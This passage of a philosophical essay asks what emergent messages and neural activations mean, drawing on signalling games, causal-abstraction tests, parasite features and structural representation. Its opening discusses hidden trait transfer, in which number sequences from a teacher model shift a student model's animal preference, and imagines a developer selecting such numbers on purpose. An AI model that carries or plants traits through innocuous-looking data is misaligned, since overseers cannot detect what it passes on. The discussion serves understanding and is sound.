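The number sequences meet the first criterion because their frequencies depend on the teacher's trait. They also affect which animal the student names, though in an unusual way. Training on the numbers changed the student's weights earlier, and the student doesn't use the numbers themselves when it names an animal.

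Unlike the caches, the hidden signal in the numbers can't be false. Suppose we mixed up two datasets, so that a student meant to learn from the owl teacher got the cat teacher's numbers. It would come to prefer cats, but it wouldn't have been misinformed, because its task was to reproduce the numbers it was given and it would have done that correctly. Similarly, a cold that passes from one person to another carries information about the first and changes the second, but the second person hasn't been told that the first is ill.

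The numbers also don't have the function of passing on the preference. Their effect on the student is not why the teacher produces them, and training rewards the student only for predicting numbers. The preference is a by-product, like the informative messages that Lowe and colleagues' agents sent to partners who never received them. But if the vector the student acquires is one that the original model already used to represent owls, then the student has a state with content, even though the numbers that produced it had none.

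That could change if someone put the effect to use. Suppose a developer tried many sets of numbers and kept the ones that made students prefer owls. Those numbers would exist because of their effect on students, which would give them an etiological function. Their content would at most be directive, something like "prefer owls", and a student that still preferred cats would have failed to follow it. The numbers would have descriptive content only if students did better when the numbers matched some fact, such as which animal the teacher preferred, and if that match explained why the developer kept using them.

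## How exactly can we say what a signal means?

When Gazzaev and colleagues' models answered science questions together, their messages clearly had content, because a wrong message did more harm than no message. But we couldn't tell whether a message conveyed a scientific fact or only "the answer is option C". Even when a signal passes every test of information and use, we may know that it has content without knowing what that content is.

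### Four objects and two messages

Suppose a sender and a receiver communicate about four equally common objects: a lemon, a lime, a truck and a bus. In each round, the receiver sees either both fruits or both vehicles and has to pick the target. The sender sees only the target and can send A or B. In training, the agents settle on A for the lemon and the bus, and B for the lime and the truck. They succeed every time, because the two candidates in a round always have different messages. With a tidier code that used one message for fruits and the other for vehicles, the receiver would have to guess.

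The receiver's response to A works equally well for the lemon and the bus, so the functional content of A is "lemon or bus". We could also say that A means "lemon" when the receiver sees fruits and "bus" when it sees vehicles, much as "the bigger one" picks out different things on different occasions. And if the bus is yellow and the truck is green, A could mean "yellow". All three readings fit every round the agents have played. If we think to test the "yellow" reading, we can add a round with a banana and a cucumber and see whether the receiver picks the yellow object.

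### Do similar things share a message?

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, propose a test that separates tidy codes from codes like this one. They call a code semantically consistent if two inputs that share a message are, on average, more alike than two inputs picked at random. If S(x) is the message for input x, the condition is

E[‖x₁ − x₂‖² | S(x₁) = S(x₂)] < E[‖x₁ − x₂‖²],

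where E stands for an average and the double bars for a distance. Put another way, the average variance among inputs that share a message must be lower than the variance among all inputs. A code that gives every input its own message passes trivially.

In our example, we can place the objects on a line, with the lemon at 1, the lime at 2, the truck at 4 and the bus at 5. The variance of the four positions is 2.5. The next table compares three codes. It also shows how often the receiver would succeed if we drew the second candidate at random from all four objects, whatever the target was.

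| Objects that share a message | Variance within a message | Success with two of a kind | Success with a random second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon and lime; truck and bus | 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| Lemon and bus; lime and truck | 2.5 | 100% | 75% |
| Lemon and truck; lime and bus | 2.25 | 100% | 75% |

The agents' code, in the second row, fails the test, because its variance is no lower than 2.5.

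Ben Zion and colleagues use the test to compare two common training tasks. In a discrimination game, such as ours, the receiver picks the target from a set of candidates. In a reconstruction game, it sees no candidates and must reproduce the input, and the loss is the squared distance between its output and the input. They prove that every optimal code in a reconstruction game is semantically consistent, assuming that the receiver can learn any rule from messages to outputs and that at least one consistent code is available to the sender. The best receiver answers each message with the average of the inputs that share it, so the remaining loss is the variance among inputs that share a message. The sender reduces this loss by grouping similar inputs. With our agents' code, the receiver would answer 3 to both messages and do no better than with no message.

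Under the same assumptions, they prove that some discrimination games have optimal codes that are not consistent. With one distractor (a wrong candidate) drawn independently of the target, the best possible loss depends only on

Σₘ P(m)²,

where P(m) is how often the sender uses message m. For a finite set of messages, this sum is smallest when all of them are equally common, and it makes no difference which inputs share one. In their own counterexample, each of six messages covers a number and its negative, such as 4 and −4. The theorem doesn't say that discrimination always leads to such codes, since a tidy code can do equally well, as the last column of our table shows. But if the distractor always resembles the target, a tidy code does worse. Ben Zion and colleagues make a similar point in an appendix, where they note that distractors of the target's own kind reward the sender for giving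 things of one kind different messages.

### What trained agents did

Ben Zion and colleagues also trained agents on Shapes, which contains computer-drawn images of single objects, and on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. Each message had four symbols from a vocabulary of ten. They scored all the agents on picking the target from 41 candidates. For agents trained on reconstruction, they counted the candidate closest to the receiver's copy as its choice. They compared the variance among images that shared a message with a baseline that shuffled the images between messages but kept the number of images per message the same.

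| Training task | Target picked | Variance within messages | Variance after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reconstruction | 31.6% | 1,334 | 2,555 |
| Shapes, discrimination | 62.0% | 2,280 | 2,794 |
| MNIST, reconstruction | 88.0% | 372 | 1,030 |
| MNIST, discrimination | 78.8% | 1,226 | 1,785 |
| MNIST, discrimination with distractors from other digits only | 87.1% | 1,382 | 1,822 |

On Shapes, the discrimination agents picked the target almost twice as often as the reconstruction agents, but their variance was only 18% below the baseline, compared with 48% for the reconstruction agents. Success at the game therefore did not reliably indicate how tidy the code was. Still, the discrimination codes were tidier than chance, which the theorem does not require or explain. The agents also departed from the theory in how many messages they used. Discrimination should favour using as many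 as possible, but on MNIST the discrimination agents used about 400 different messages and the reconstruction agents used about 2,500.

The last row shows how much the test depends on the choice of distance. The receiver in this game never had to tell two sevens apart, and the messages matched the digits much better than shuffled ones did, with the largest improvement of the three MNIST games. Yet their variance was only 24% below the baseline. The measure compares images, and two sevens can look quite different. To tell whether a message means "seven", we need a distance on which all sevens are close together. The choice of distance, like the choice of states in Skyrms's vector, partly determines the answer.

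Ben Zion and colleagues call semantic consistency a prerequisite for meaningful communication. This seems too strong, because message A has a definite functional content and always leads the receiver to the right object. The test is better at showing whether a message's content is likely to match an ordinary word, but even then it can mislead because it takes an average. For example, the code in the third row of our first table passes, with 2.25 against 2.5, though both its messages mix a fruit with a vehicle.

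### Agents that agreed only with each other

These theorems help explain the older result about agents that could communicate about visual noise. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) report in *How agents see things* that when both agents saw the same two photographs, they picked the target 100% of the time in tests, and 95% of the time when random numbers replaced the photographs. In a second version, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same kinds of object, such as two different beavers, which should have made it harder to rely on superficial details. These agents scored 83% on photographs and 87% on noise.

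Bouchacourt and Baroni also measured how similar each pair of photographs was in the input, in the sender's internal vectors, and in the receiver's. In successful runs of the first version, the sender's similarities correlated with the receiver's at 0.98, but either agent's correlated with the input's at only 0.33. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender's vectors. For photographs of a telephone and a cabin in a field, the similarity rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

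When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped which of two noise inputs was the target, the sender's most likely symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The sender was therefore comparing the two inputs, not naming the target. A symbol may have meant something like "the one with more of this", where "this" is a pattern we have no word for. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) adds that agents could win discrimination games with codes computed from an image's pixels, much as a computer derives a short code from a file.

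### Any network and any algorithm

With messages, we at least know where one signal stops and the next begins. With activations, we also have to decide how to divide thousands of numbers into parts that might have contents. Researchers often do this with an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activations into a new list of numbers. They then propose that some of the new numbers hold a variable from an algorithm, and test the proposal as follows:

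1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Use the map to translate both sets of activations.
3. Replace the numbers for the variable in the base with those from the source.
4. Translate back and let the network finish.
5. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

If the outputs always agree, the algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network, which roughly means it is a higher-level description of what the network does.

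*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this test is uninformative if the map can be as complicated as we like. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, under fairly weak conditions. The main ones are that different inputs never produce the same activations and that, at each layer, some activations would lead to each possible output. Because the activations identify the exact input, a complicated enough map can contain the algorithm itself, whatever the network does. It can work like a lookup table that pairs every swap with activations leading to the output the algorithm requires.

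In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, an algorithm could match a network even when the network couldn't do the task. The task was to continue texts such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the correct answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record which of the two people is giving, and outputs the other person. When the map was a neural network, this algorithm matched language models with random weights 100% of the time. It also matched trained models that were too small to learn the task.

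The match broke down when the test texts used names that were not in the map's training data. This suggests requiring a map to work on new kinds of input, which would exclude maps that only memorise. But the map for the random models had already worked on new texts with familiar names, so how much this requirement excludes depends on how new the inputs are.

### An old problem about structure

Williams traces this problem back at least to 1928, when the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members can be arranged to have a given structure, so if we know only that the world has that structure, we know little more than how many things it contains.

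The same difficulty arose over what it takes for a physical system to run a program. One early answer was that a system runs a program if its states can be paired with the program's so that the changes match. Hilary Putnam later argued that on such a definition a rock runs every program of a certain simple kind, and John Searle argued that a wall could run a word processor. Many philosophers replied that the match must also hold for changes that could have happened but didn't. Intervening on a network tests whether it does, but Sutter and colleagues proved that interventions don't help if we can choose any translation.

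*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* shows that a small translation can change how a circuit seems to compute its answer. Suppose a circuit judges whether two pairs of inputs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. It works out the answer in one step, and a separate part, which the output doesn't depend on, records whether the first pair matches. From these two values we can calculate whether the second pair matches. If we relabel the circuit in terms of whether each pair matches, we get one that first checks each pair and then compares the results. The paper warns that loose rules for translation may lead to too many claims about what a system represents.

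### Simple maps

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which take weighted sums of the activations. This rules out the perfect matches with random language models, because linear maps came close to a perfect match only with a fully trained model. But some networks seem to encode information in ways that no linear map can recover, in which case the restriction excludes a correct interpretation. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy, and recommend deciding case by case.

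Even a simple map can also make a network appear to use information that it doesn't use. Suppose the corridor network contains two numbers. The first, n, is 1 when the corridor looks blocked and 0 when it looks clear, and the mover detours if n is at least 1. The second, c, is 1 when the floor is red and 0 when it is grey, and nothing later in the network uses it. We translate these numbers into c and v = n − c. This map is linear and reversible, since n = v + c. In a clear corridor with a grey floor, all the numbers are 0. We replace c with 1, taken from a round with a red floor, and leave v unchanged. When we translate back, n is 0 + 1 = 1, so the mover detours. Our map alone created this link between floor colour and detours, but the result makes it look as though the network uses the colour to decide.

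*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports such cases in real language models. The team looked for a feature that makes the verb plural when the subject is a woman, as in "the woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English should have such a feature, but they found a direction that worked this way by using a nearly rotational linear map. The carried 1 in addition was a less obvious case. In Llama-3.1-8B, they could swap the supposed carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, which should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps often worked. Yet when they removed the part of the activations the map had picked out, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They also prove that maps limited to rotations can mislead in the same way, though under stricter conditions.

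### Readings that the receiver uses

The removal test suggests a second restriction, that an interpretation must pick out something the rest of the network normally uses. In the corridor network, removing n stops the detours but removing c changes nothing, so the restriction excludes the colour of the floor and the warmth of the scout's processor. It also excludes the perfect matches with random networks, because a network that can't do the task has no success for an interpretation to explain.

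It can be hard to tell what a network normally uses. Sutter and colleagues accept that a small drop in accuracy after removing a part does not prove that the part is unused, because language models can sometimes compensate for its absence. They also define only informally what it takes for two directions to be causally unrelated. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every corresponding intervention, this does not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. To show that, we also need to assign each variable its own part of the network.

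Even when we know exactly which part the receiver uses, we may not know what that part represents. The receiver in the four-object game uses message A on every round, whether A means "yellow" or "lemon or bus". Likewise, the mover's use of m1 doesn't tell us whether m1 means "blocked" or "dark shape".

### Structure that explains success

A third proposal is that a set of states represents whatever shares its structure, provided the system uses that shared structure to succeed. Two structures correspond if we can pair their members so that the relations match, as the distances between points on a map match the distances between towns. The idea is attractive for language models that have processed only text, because it suggests how they might represent things they have had no contact with. Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable and learns to imitate the messages.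 They argued that it could never represent coconuts because it has no contact with any, but perhaps the arrangement of its internal states could match the arrangement of things on land.

Williams reviews several correspondences of this kind. In some language models, the activations for colour words are similar to one another in roughly the way the colours are. In others, activations along one direction follow the dates of events mentioned in a text. Such a correspondence shows little on its own, because a direction that puts three events in order also matches three temperatures in order, or the same three events in reverse if we read it from the other end.

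The stronger requirement has three parts. The system must have a task, the outcome must depend on a component whose structure resembles something relevant to the task, and success must depend on how close the resemblance is. Rats, for example, have neurons called place cells, each most active when the rat is in a certain place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be strongly connected to each other. On some models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find a short path. If the connections did not match the layout of the rat's surroundings, the rat would take worse routes, so the cells represent that layout and not some other structure that the connections happen to match.

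This excludes coincidences, but it doesn't specify a language model's task, so the relevant match may still be with patterns in the text. A structure can also fit the right surroundings in more than one way. If the two halves of a rat's cage were mirror images, we couldn't tell from the connections between place cells which half a cell stood for. We would have to see where the rat was when the cell was active.

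For similar reasons, we can't settle what a model represents by comparing it with another model. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that larger models organise their inputs in increasingly similar ways because they all approximate one underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that similar organisation does not determine what the models represent. They cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that the number of chance correlations grows with model size. Correcting for this removed much of the similarity, though some local similarity remained. In the noise experiment, the sender and receiver had almost identical patterns of similarity between photographs, but both placed a cabin close to a telephone.

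### Accepting more than one answer

Some readings satisfy all of these restrictions, and we may have to accept, as Bergman does for the frog, that none of them is the single correct one. Bergman argues that a theory of content can leave content partly open and still do what we want it to do. We want a signal's content to set a standard of correctness, to make sense of the behaviour the signal leads to, and to be something the signal indicates. Several compatible contents can meet these requirements together, each covering one respect in which a signal can be correct.

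One objection is that a claim is either true or not, so it can't be true in one respect and false in another. Bergman answers that truth may belong to each of a signal's contents rather than to the signal itself. When a shadow falls across a clear corridor, m1 would then have one true content, "dark shape", and one false content, "blocked". We can still ask how often m1 is false, as long as we say which content we mean.

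We can accept some openness in what a signal means and still rule out some contents. A cannot mean "fruit", for example, because the receiver would fail if it treated A that way. Contrived contents that fit everything so far, such as "an insect before a certain date, or an airgun pellet after it", are harder to rule out. Bergman excludes them by distinguishing natural from contrived resemblances, a distinction the theory leaves unexplained. Anyone who prefers simple maps to lookup tables makes much the same distinction, also without fully defending it. That seems acceptable, since most scientific inference depends on something similar.

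We can sometimes get a more definite answer by training the agents further. Suppose we showed the receiver in the four-object game a banana and a cucumber, and it picked the banana when it received A. We would know how it was disposed to respond, but nothing in its training would make that response right or wrong. Suppose we then trained the agents on many new pairs of yellow and green things, rewarding them when the receiver picked the target. They would keep a code based on colour because it worked for all of these pairs, and A would come to mean "yellow". Before that training, there may be no fact about whether A meant "yellow" or "lemon or bus".
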